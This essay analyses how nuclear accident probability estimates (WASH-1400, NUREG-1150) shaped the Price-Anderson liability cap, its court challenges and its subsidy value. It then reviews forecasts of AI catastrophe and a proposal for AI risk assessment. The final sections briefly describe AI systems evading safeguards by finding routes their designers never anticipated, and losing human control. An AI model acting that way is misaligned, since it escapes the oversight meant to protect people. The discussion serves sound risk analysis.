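WASH-1400 was right that a core could melt without causing a disaster, since very little radioactivity escaped at Three Mile Island. In some ways it was too pessimistic. It assumed that a core that began to melt would melt completely and eventually get through the containment, but the core at Three Mile Island stayed inside the reactor vessel.

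The accident was harder to reconcile with the estimated frequency. American reactors of this general type had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by then was only 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's stated range, it was about 10%. If the true rate was 12 times lower than the study's estimate, as the industry analysts thought most likely, the chance was about 1 in 600. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it is stronger evidence against the lower estimates.

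WASH-1400 estimated the cost of evacuation and contamination, but not of lawsuits. Insurers eventually paid $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident. That is about $180,000 for each of the 400 reactor-years up to the accident, while WASH-1400's core-melt rate would imply at most $7,000 per reactor-year for a $140 million policy. Spread over the roughly 5,000 reactor-years that American plants have now run, the $71 million is about $14,000 per reactor-year. An insurer pricing from claims alone would have reached very different figures depending on the year.

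### Counting core melts since then

How well the study matches later experience depends on what one counts. Reactors worldwide have now operated for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, including the 1986 accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, where three cores melted.

| What one counts | Core melts or accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
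| American water-cooled reactors, to March 1979 | 1 | about 400 | 1 in 400 |
| American water-cooled reactors, to now | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Power reactors worldwide, counting accidents | 3 | about 20,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Power reactors worldwide, counting melted cores | 5 | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 20,000, American reactors would by now have had about a 22% chance of at least one core melt, so the American record is compatible with the study. Worldwide, the same rate predicts one core melt. If core melts were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, and the chance of five or more would be 0.4%.

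But the three meltdowns at Fukushima weren't independent, because one tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the backup power. A liability cap applies to each accident, so Fukushima probably counts once for that purpose. It's hardly fair, though, to discount the meltdowns for sharing a cause when testing whether PRA handles common causes. WASH-1400 treated a loss of all power as one of the main dangers, but it dismissed tidal waves in a few sentences as a negligible risk, since designers were supposed to allow for the highest water they could expect.

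Defenders of the study can reasonably exclude Chernobyl because its reactor was a different type from those Rasmussen's team analysed. They can also argue that operators fixed many weaknesses after each accident, so the historical average overstates today's risk. Critics can add accidents that the table leaves out, such as the 1966 partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Several of these choices are defensible, but each one changes a count of five or fewer, and people often make them after they know which accidents happened.

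Counting near misses gets more information from a short record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a study of this kind that the NRC published in 1982. Researchers went through 19,400 reports of unusual events at American plants from 1969 to 1979, found 169 that could have been early steps toward severe core damage, and judged 52 of them significant. They estimated how close each had come to such damage. Three Mile Island counted as 100%, and the Browns Ferry fire came second. This method uses far more of the record than counting melted cores does, but analysts still need a model of the plant to decide how close a near miss was.

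### Later NRC studies

The NRC returned to Surry and Peach Bottom in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that it completed in 1990. Having learned from the trouble over WASH-1400, it also appointed an international committee of experts to review the new study. For failures that begin inside the plant, the new average estimates were about 1 core melt in 25,000 reactor-years at Surry and 1 in 220,000 at Peach Bottom, both lower than before. But fires and earthquakes were now estimated to add about as much risk as these internal failures, or more. The estimates for earthquakes at Surry were hundreds of times higher than WASH-1400's 1 in 10 million, and varied several-fold depending on whose earthquake data the analysts used. In 2012 the NRC published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which concentrated on the consequences of accidents at the same two plants. SOARCA found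 that severe accidents would develop more slowly and release less radioactivity than earlier studies had assumed, leaving time to evacuate, so the risk of early deaths was close to zero. However, it covered only a few relatively likely accidents and didn't try to include the rarest ones. It also didn't estimate property damage, so its results can't replace WASH-1400's dollar figures in choosing a cap.

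## How risk estimates entered later caps, the courts and subsidy calculations

Calculated accident probabilities first had a chance to change the cap in 1974. The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in August 1977, and the draft of WASH-1400 appeared while Congress was working on an extension. Congress passed a bill that would have let it cancel the extension once the Joint Committee had evaluated the study. President Gerald Ford vetoed it in October, because he thought Congress couldn't constitutionally undo a law with a resolution that never went to the president. Congress dropped that clause, and Ford signed a new bill at the end of 1975.

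### 1975: the same limit, paid by different people

The vetoed bill would have used WASH-1400 to decide whether to keep protecting the industry, not how large the fund should be. The 1975 law left the limit at $560 million.

WASH-1400 could be used to defend the $560 million figure or a much higher one. It estimated the chance of property damage above $560 million at only about 1 in 500,000 per reactor-year, but covering every accident down to a probability of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year would have taken $3 billion for property damage alone. Choosing between these sums requires deciding what probability is small enough to ignore, and the law set no such threshold.

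The Joint Committee cited construction schedules as the reason to act quickly. In a passage from its 1975 report, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Nuclear Regulation*, it explained that plants then being planned wouldn't get construction permits until 1977 or 1978. Reactor manufacturers and engineering firms were already demanding contracts they could cancel if the protection lapsed.

The law did change who would pay, by introducing the retrospective premium. The NRC could set it anywhere from $2 million to $5 million per large reactor. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Analysis of the Price-Anderson Act* (1980) that the NRC chose $5 million after studying the utilities' cash flow and accounts. The NRC chose that figure partly because it wanted to phase out the government's layer as early as possible. With 80 reactors, $400 million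 from the owners and $160 million of private insurance would total exactly $560 million, with no federal money.

So the premium was based on what owners could pay, and the target was the old limit of $560 million. In 1978, according to Chief Justice Warren Burger, the owners of 63 reactors would have contributed $315 million toward that limit and insurers $140 million, leaving the government to pay $105 million. Each new reactor then reduced the government's share by $5 million without increasing the total available to victims. After the combined coverage from owners and insurers passed $560 million in 1982, each new reactor raised the cap by $5 million, regardless of its location.

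The premium also spread the cost of an accident evenly, so the utility that caused it would owe the same $5 million per reactor as every other utility. That utility would still lose its own plant, which was probably a much stronger reason to be careful than the premium.

### Duke Power in the district court

In 1973, an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued the company and the government, arguing that the cap was unconstitutional. Judge McMillan of the federal district court ruled for them after a four-day hearing in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977).

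To bring the case, the plaintiffs had to show that the Act was harming them, so they argued that Duke wouldn't finish the plants without it. Much of their evidence came from the industry. Ingersoll-Rand had told Congress in 1975 that it would stop supplying key components without a limit on its liability. A small firm that made what it called very minute parts said it probably wouldn't bid. The cap's opponents therefore had to prove the industry's main argument for it, while its defenders argued that the plants would go ahead anyway.

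McMillan reproduced WASH-1400's tables of damage and probability, then set out the objections to them. The Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that the study understated the risk by a factor of between one and several hundred. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified that core melts were perhaps ten times as likely as the study estimated. He put the chance of at least one core melt among 100 reactors over 40 years at between 20% and 80%. The study's own rate gives 18%, close to the bottom of Kendall's range.

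McMillan found that a catastrophe was a real possibility on either side's odds, and he didn't choose between the experts. "The court is not a bookie," he wrote. He based his decision on the size of the potential damage. Some courts were valuing a single life at well over $1 million, and a dam failure in a thinly populated part of Idaho had reportedly caused about $1 billion in property damage. Contaminating a few hundred square miles of the Carolinas could therefore cost far more than $560 million. He held that the amount victims could recover was "not rationally related to the potential losses".

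This reasoning treats probability as pass or fail. The chance that an accident at any of Duke's four new reactors would cause property damage above the cap during their working lives was about 1 in 3,000 if WASH-1400 was right, and about 1 in 300 if Kendall was. Neither risk is fanciful, but a legislature might reasonably treat them differently. McMillan gave no reason why it shouldn't, beyond saying that responsible governments and businesses don't place such risks on bystanders.

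He also held that the Act encouraged carelessness, gave victims nothing adequate in return for their lost rights, and unfairly made a few people bear the cost of power that benefited everyone.

### The Supreme Court's answer

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1978 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* It accepted McMillan's finding that Duke probably wouldn't finish the plants without the Act. The finding let the plaintiffs sue, but it also helped defeat them because it showed that a cap served Congress's aim of getting private companies to build reactors.

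The main disagreement was about how closely a court should examine the figure. Burger's opinion treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which a court upholds unless the challenger shows that Congress acted arbitrarily and irrationally. The Court assumed that $560 million might not cover every accident, adding that "the hard truth is that no one can ever know". It admitted that the figure was in one sense arbitrary but upheld it as reasonable, because experts considered claims above it exceedingly unlikely and Congress would probably provide more money if they occurred.

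A low probability of damage above $560 million doesn't show why the cap should be that amount rather than another, though. On WASH-1400's figures, the Court could also have called damage above $150 million or above $3 billion remote, and upheld either cap. The decision is therefore poor evidence that Congress chose well. This isn't a defect in the legal test, which leaves the choice to Congress.

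The evidence that claims above the limit were unlikely was also weaker than the Court's opinion suggests. The Court quoted the Joint Committee's 1965 report, which called such claims "exceedingly remote" before anyone had a usable estimate of their probability. WASH-1400 provided a better basis in 1975, but the NRC stopped relying on the study's estimate of overall risk within seven months of the Court's decision.

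The 1975 amendments had already committed Congress to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" after an accident that exceeded the cap. This requires Congress to act but doesn't give victims a right to any particular sum. *The Price-Anderson Act — Limited Liability for the Nuclear Industry* (Reitze and Rowe, 1987) reports that Frederick Bernthal, an NRC commissioner, later thought it very unlikely that Congress would make taxpayers pay.

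The Court dealt with McMillan's other objections more easily, noting that the cap didn't loosen the licensing rules and that a utility that had an accident might well suffer the largest loss. Victims got a guaranteed fund, didn't have to prove fault, and didn't have to rush to sue before others collected everything a bankrupt company had. The Court doubted that a utility or parts maker could pay a judgment anywhere near $560 million. This is probably the best argument for the Act, although it supports a guaranteed fund more directly than a limit on what a company owes once that fund runs out.

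All nine justices voted to reverse McMillan, but three of them thought the courts shouldn't have heard the case at all. One of the three, Potter Stewart, called it "sheer speculation" that a major accident would ever occur.

### From $560 million to $7 billion

In its 1980 report, the GAO called the $560 million limit "completely arbitrary". It said the original $500 million was chosen because a claim of that size wouldn't seriously disturb the federal budget, which differs from Ramey's explanation. Neither explanation involves an estimate of accident costs.

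The GAO wanted the NRC to work out a realistic limit from accident scenarios, taking account of each plant's size, design and nearby population. The NRC was reluctant to take a position, saying that revising the Act required value judgments about who should carry the financial burden. The GAO replied that such judgments should rest on expert studies as far as possible. Both were partly right, since an accident study could show what losses a limit would leave uncovered, but someone would still have to decide how much of those losses victims should bear.

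The figures in the GAO's report show how much depended on the basis for the limit:

| Basis | Amount in 1980 |
|---|---|
| Existing limit | $560 million |
| $15 million from each of 70 reactors, plus private insurance | about $1.2 billion |
| 1957 limit, adjusted for inflation | $1.4 billion |
| Government layer with the same share of the federal budget as in 1957 | $3.5 billion, before insurance and premiums |
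| Damage if the Three Mile Island accident had been much worse | $2.8 billion to $16.8 billion |

The $15 million came from an informal NRC survey of large utilities, which suggested that a premium of $10 million to $15 million wouldn't seriously disturb their cash flow. The damage estimate came from a rough analysis by the Federal Insurance Administration. None of these amounts was calculated from an accident probability.

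In 1983 the NRC proposed removing the fixed limit on total liability. Owners would pay up to $10 million per reactor each year until they had paid all the claims. Nobody would have to estimate the worst possible accident, because a larger accident would mean more years of payments. The government would need to know only how much the owners could afford in a year. But victims of a very large accident might wait decades for their money, and the owners would carry a debt of unknown size. By 1987 a majority of the commissioners preferred a higher but finite limit.

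The limit was then about $700 million, made up of $5 million from each of 108 reactors and $160 million of insurance. Reitze and Rowe calculated that it had risen 25% since 1957, while the cost of living had risen 278%. Even many of the industry's critics wanted to revise the Act rather than let it expire. Without the Act, if a utility went bankrupt after an accident, victims might have only its private insurance to draw on. Reitze and Rowe also objected that retrospective premiums put off raising the money until after an accident. They wanted the utilities to create their own compensation fund if insurers wouldn't provide enough cover.

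In 1987 the GAO compared the $700 million limit with estimates of what a catastrophic accident would cost at each of more than 100 plants. The estimates ranged from less than $100 million to more than $15 billion, mainly because some plants had far more people and property nearby than others. They assumed a very severe release, so they showed how much a fund might have to pay but not how often. The limit looked inadequate for many sites, although it was more than enough for the least costly accidents.

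Congress let new coverage lapse in August 1987 and renewed the Act a year later. According to Bailey and colleagues, the 1988 law raised the maximum retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, with an inflation adjustment every five years. Insurance and the retrospective premiums together then came to $7.34 billion.

This is the strongest evidence that accident estimates moved the cap. The new total was ten times the old one and exceeded the GAO's estimates for most plants, and the recent Chernobyl accident had made a large release much easier to imagine. But the figure of $63 million per reactor doesn't follow from the estimates. Covering the most expensive accident on the GAO's list would have taken about $135 million per reactor. Congress also kept a single limit for all plants, although the GAO's estimates varied between sites by a factor of more than 100. The estimates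 probably helped persuade Congress that the old limit was too low, but the new total was calculated from a sum per reactor and the number of reactors.

Congress also limited an owner's payments to $10 million per reactor in any one year, so that the premium wouldn't bankrupt the companies supposed to provide the money. The NRC's consultants have since tested whether owners could afford larger payments. For their 1998 report, Bailey and colleagues used 1996 company accounts to calculate how various premiums would affect earnings, cash flow and the ability to pay interest. Arceneaux and colleagues did the same with 2018 accounts.

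### 2024: forty more years of the same formula

Congress extended the Act to 2025 in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In March 2024, Congress extended the Act again, to the end of 2065, and kept the formula for large reactors. This latest extension lasts forty years, whereas the first renewals lasted about ten years each and gave Congress regular occasions to reconsider the limit.

The table shows how the total has changed:

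| Year | Private insurance | Premium per reactor | Reactors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $140 million | $5 million | 63 | $560 million, including $105 million from the government |
| 1987 | $160 million | $5 million | 108 | $700 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $63 million | about 113 | $7.34 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $158 million | 95 | $15.5 billion |

The last row leaves out the possible 5% surcharge. The premium per reactor has risen to 2.5 times its 1988 level, roughly in line with consumer prices. The total hasn't kept up with inflation, because there are fewer reactors. The 1988 total of $7.34 billion would be about $19 billion at 2023 prices.

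Between those two dates the NRC completed NUREG-1150 and SOARCA, and three cores melted at Fukushima. The formula has no term for any of this. If new research suggested that accidents were ten times less likely or ten times more expensive, it would not change the limit unless Congress changed the law.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

Economists have made more direct use of accident probabilities, to estimate how much the cap is worth to reactor owners. The GAO concluded in 1980 that the Act subsidised the industry but put no value on the subsidy. Bailey and colleagues described the cost to the public as negligible. To choose between these descriptions, one needs the part of the expected loss that lies above the cap:

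**Yearly subsidy per reactor = yearly chance of an accident above the cap × average damage above the cap**

Interpolating between the results published in WASH-1400 gives roughly $1,300 per reactor-year in expected property damage above the old $560 million limit. The study's average for all property damage was $2 million a year for 100 reactors, so by its figures the subsidy for property damage can't exceed $20,000 per reactor-year.

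Deaths would add to it. Kendall's summary of the study gives an average of about 400 later cancer deaths per core melt. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, that is one death per reactor every 50 years. Valuing each death at $1 million adds another $20,000 per reactor per year, some of which the fund would cover. If the Environmental Protection Agency was right that the true risk might be several hundred times higher, the $1,300 could become several hundred thousand dollars.

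Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated a far larger subsidy of about $60 million per reactor-year under the old cap and about $22 million under the 1988 one. They inferred how likely losses of each size were from what insurers charged for limited cover and from official estimates of the worst accident, then valued the losses above the cap. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in the calculation, which reduced the $22 million to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000.

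One way to compare these results is to ask how often accidents would have to happen to produce them. Suppose first that an accident above the cap exceeds it by $10 billion on average, then by $100 billion, and that the subsidy is purely an expected loss:

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor-year | Accident rate if the excess is $10 billion | Accident rate if the excess is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
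| Dubin and Rothwell, old limit | $60 million | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1988 limit | $22 million | 1 in 450 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years without an accident that exceeded the cap. If such accidents happened once in 450 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the $22 million is very hard to defend as an expected loss unless the average excess is far above $10 billion. At 1 in 4,300 the chance is about 31%, and the record is too short to distinguish that rate from much lower ones. With an average excess of $10 billion, even the Congressional Budget Office's estimate implies that accidents above the cap are slightly more common than WASH-1400 estimated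 core melts of any kind to be.

Much of the spread depends on where the probabilities come from. Insurers' prices include a risk load, which is a charge on top of expected losses for the capital they put at risk. At the pools' 1957 minimum of $1,000 per million, $10 billion of cover above the cap would cost $10 million a year. If a loss that used all of that cover happened once in a million reactor-years, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year. Pool representatives told the GAO in 1980 that even Three Mile Island hadn't given them an actuarial basis for judging nuclear safety, so a researcher who infers accident probabilities from their premiums may mostly be measuring the charge for capital.

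Whether that is a mistake depends on the definition of a subsidy. If the subsidy is the harm that victims or taxpayers can expect to bear, the risk load doesn't belong in it. If it is what the industry would have to pay for the same protection on the open market, the risk load does belong and could make up most of the subsidy. But that market price is hypothetical, because no insurer has ever offered $10 billion of nuclear liability cover.

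Subsidy estimates also depend on the level of the cap. Dubin and Rothwell's estimate fell by almost two-thirds when the cap rose tenfold, and by 2008 the cap was above $10 billion. Estimates that ignore bankruptcy overstate what owners gain from the cap.

For a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, $22 million is about 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour and $600,000 is less than 0.01 cents. The Congressional Budget Office's figure is less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant. Even with such a small average, the small parts maker in the Duke case had reason to want a cap, because one accident could have ruined it without one.

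## Estimates of the probability and cost of an AI catastrophe

There are many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe but almost no losses to check them against. Most are opinions that people gave when asked, like the WASH-740 experts' probabilities of a major reactor release. Those differed by a factor of 10,000, and opinions about AI differ at least as much. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates from two computer scientists, 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun.

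One expert's estimate is weak evidence when another's is so different. Researchers have therefore asked large groups for estimates, and in one project the forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other.

### The researcher survey and the 2022 tournament

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains, each participant got one of three versions of a question about extinction:

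| Event | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |

The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general category includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. The 100-year limit did not change the median. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but many probably picked a small round number without working it out. The mean for the first version was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. An insurer using that mean would calculate an expected loss three times as high as one using the median.

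Estimates depend even more on who is asked. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer before the event of between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who come to such an event are probably more worried than most, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had improved a lot in the two years since the first survey.

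The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, chose the participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament more carefully. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, 89 of them experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages, starting with individual forecasts and ending with debates in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

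The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, published in 2023, gives a median estimate of 3% among AI experts for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and 0.38% among superforecasters. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, the medians are 12% and about 2%. Months of debate barely brought the two groups' estimates closer.

### Why debate didn't settle it

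One explanation comes from Field's survey, which found that many AI experts are very good at machine learning but know little about the main arguments in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the two camps Field identified. One regards AI as a tool that people can control, and gives low probabilities of catastrophe. The other regards AI as an agent that people can't control.

This could mean the sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who are already worried are also more likely to study AI safety, so a survey can't easily separate what people learned from what they already believed. The tournament has the same problem, because some of its experts had chosen careers in catastrophic risk.

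The tournament's organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. By 2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that accuracy had no meaningful correlation with forecasters' views of extinction risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to prefer a panel's answer to any one member's, at least for short-term questions.

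Waiting won't settle the argument about extinction either. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.38% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.6%, compared with 97% for one who put the risk at 3%. The outcome would favor the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers to questions about catastrophes asked in May and June 2026.

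One question again concerned AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, this time within a five-year period. The organisers asked for separate forecasts for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
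|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the 2022 medians of 2% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. Perhaps much of the earlier disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters did expect slower progress. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, compared with the experts' 24.6%. But the LEAP panel has different members from the 2022 groups, so the match could be a coincidence. Its members also disagreed about how society would respond. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill so many people.

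LEAP's forecasters also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters aren't generally less worried about AI than experts. Forecasters most often expected the event to involve an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

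*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers shorter-term risks in more detail. It reports on a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts rated 24 types of AI risk in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, reading each other's reasons between rounds. The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy.

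If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. If people took cost-effective precautions, the experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities was 12%, according to MIT Sloan.

These numbers are hard to combine because the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the top two. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 89%. The figures don't show how much the risks overlap, so the panel's true total could be anywhere from about 20% to something much higher.

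Saeri and colleagues' estimates are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's forecasters gave the smaller event a 62% chance overall, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Any disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion of damage would also count as LEAP's smaller event, so it can't be more likely than that event. Yet Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 21.5% over about the same period to catastrophes from dangerous capabilities alone. Some of these experts may have included intangible damage, which LEAP's question excludes. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can raise, and they caution that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

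The levels of harm also leave a gap that matters when choosing a cap. Saeri and colleagues describe "severe" harm as financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm as losses starting at $100 billion. An accident that cost $16 billion, about the present American nuclear cap, would fit neither level.

### Accuracy about AI progress

Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI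 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

The 2022 tournament showed the same pattern. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level that month.

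Experts can be right about AI capabilities and still be wrong about catastrophe, because a very capable AI system causes a disaster only if someone misuses it or it acts harmfully, the safeguards fail, and nobody contains the damage in time. A forecaster could misjudge any of these conditions. Todd's scoring includes a case where accuracy about capabilities and accuracy about their effects differed. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do but correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

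Todd's results matter for anyone whose estimate depended on slow progress. The median LEAP expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. Someone who agrees that a catastrophe is five times as likely in the rapid scenario, and has just seen AI progress faster than expected, should give that scenario more weight, which raises their overall estimate. Todd's results don't show whether 1% and 5% were good estimates for those scenarios.

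### From a forecast to a yearly loss

Insurers sell cover by the year, so to price AI liability they need the yearly probability of losses of each size, from perhaps $1 billion to $1 trillion. Lawmakers need the same figures to decide on a cap. Estimates of extinction risk don't help with either task, because nobody would be left to claim, and neither do estimates of risk by the end of the century, because they cover too long a period.

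The period an estimate covers is also easily misreported. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, an AI company, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone was over 10% "within the next decade". The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific without having data behind them. But she then describes his claim as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030.

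If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years converts to a yearly chance like this:

**Yearly chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)**

For the 21.5% over five years, this gives 1 − 0.785^(1/5), or 4.7%. The table applies the same formula to LEAP's forecasts for 2030, counting four and a half years from the survey. It assumes that every catastrophe uses up a compensation fund of $100 billion:

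| Forecast | Yearly chance | Expected annual loss to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AI kills a tenth of humanity, slow progress | 1 in 5,600 | $18 million |
| LEAP, AI kills a tenth of humanity, rapid progress | 1 in 450 | $220 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 1 in 21 | $4.7 billion |

The highest figure is about 260 times the lowest, and much of that gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. LEAP counts only events that kill more than 800 million people, so its rates exclude many smaller disasters that would still empty the fund. Saeri and colleagues' definition includes harms such as the collapse of democracy, which might not give anyone a valid claim. The rate an insurer needs is probably between these, but neither panel has estimated it.

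Combining the two LEAP rows also requires the probability of rapid progress. The panel has published a figure of 23% for its rapid scenario, but this is the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the scenario fitted best, which isn't quite a probability. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented the figure as a plain probability, and the institute corrected it after criticism.

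These AI estimates cover the whole world, not individual companies. WASH-1400, by contrast, gave its results per reactor-year, so an insurer could multiply them by the number of reactors on the policy. If ten AI developers shared the risk in the last row equally, each would account for $470 million a year. But their shares would differ, and some of the risk would come from people using models that anyone can download.

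A few forecasting questions are closer to what an insurer would ask. The small play-money prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covered an AI incident with $1 billion of damage, counting each death as $10 million. In mid-2025, traders put the chance at 53% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. If no such incident has happened before the year in question, these figures imply a 4% chance during 2029 and a 36% chance during 2030. It's hard to see why 2030 would be eight or nine times as dangerous as 2029, so the yearly odds are probably an accident of too few people trading.

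LEAP's question about the smaller event has enough forecasters, but it combines very different losses. A 62% chance by the end of 2050 is about 3.9% a year. If every such event cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be $3.9 billion a year. But an accident that killed exactly 50 people would also count, and at $10 million per death it would cost $500 million. If every event cost that much, the expected loss would be $19 million a year. The forecast is compatible with both figures.

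LEAP's experts also forecast dollar losses from cybercrime reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. The $24 billion difference between the two medians is a usable estimate of what faster AI progress might cost per year. But these figures combine a very large number of frauds and thefts. A liability cap applies to one accident, and the totals don't show how often a single attack would cause $10 billion of damage.

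### Adapting PRA to AI

The nuclear industry used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which builds up an overall probability from the failures of a plant's parts, instead of asking for one directly. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation, has proposed a version for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes this version and explains why the nuclear method can't be applied to AI unchanged.

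WASH-1400's analysts could divide a reactor into pumps, valves and generators, and look up how often each kind failed. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't usefully divide a neural network this way. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and researchers who study its internal workings can't yet give failure rates for its parts.

The Surry and Peach Bottom reactors also stayed much the same from year to year, so failures in one year were evidence about the next. Developers retrain AI models and release new versions, and users keep giving them new tools and tasks, so an estimate for one version may not hold for the next.

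Reactor and AI risk assessments differ most in the accident sequences. An AI system pursuing a goal may find a route that its designers never considered, and the analyst's event tree won't have a branch for it. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. WASH-1400 couldn't prove that its list of sequences was complete either, but it didn't have to account for a reactor that could find new ways around its backup pumps.

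The method starts with a list of a system's features, including its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access. Assessors work forwards from each feature to the harm it might cause, and backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They combine this reasoning with test results to choose one band for the likelihood of each harm and another for its severity, with each band covering roughly a factor of ten. They record their evidence and assumptions for every choice, and a workbook adds up the results in a "report card".

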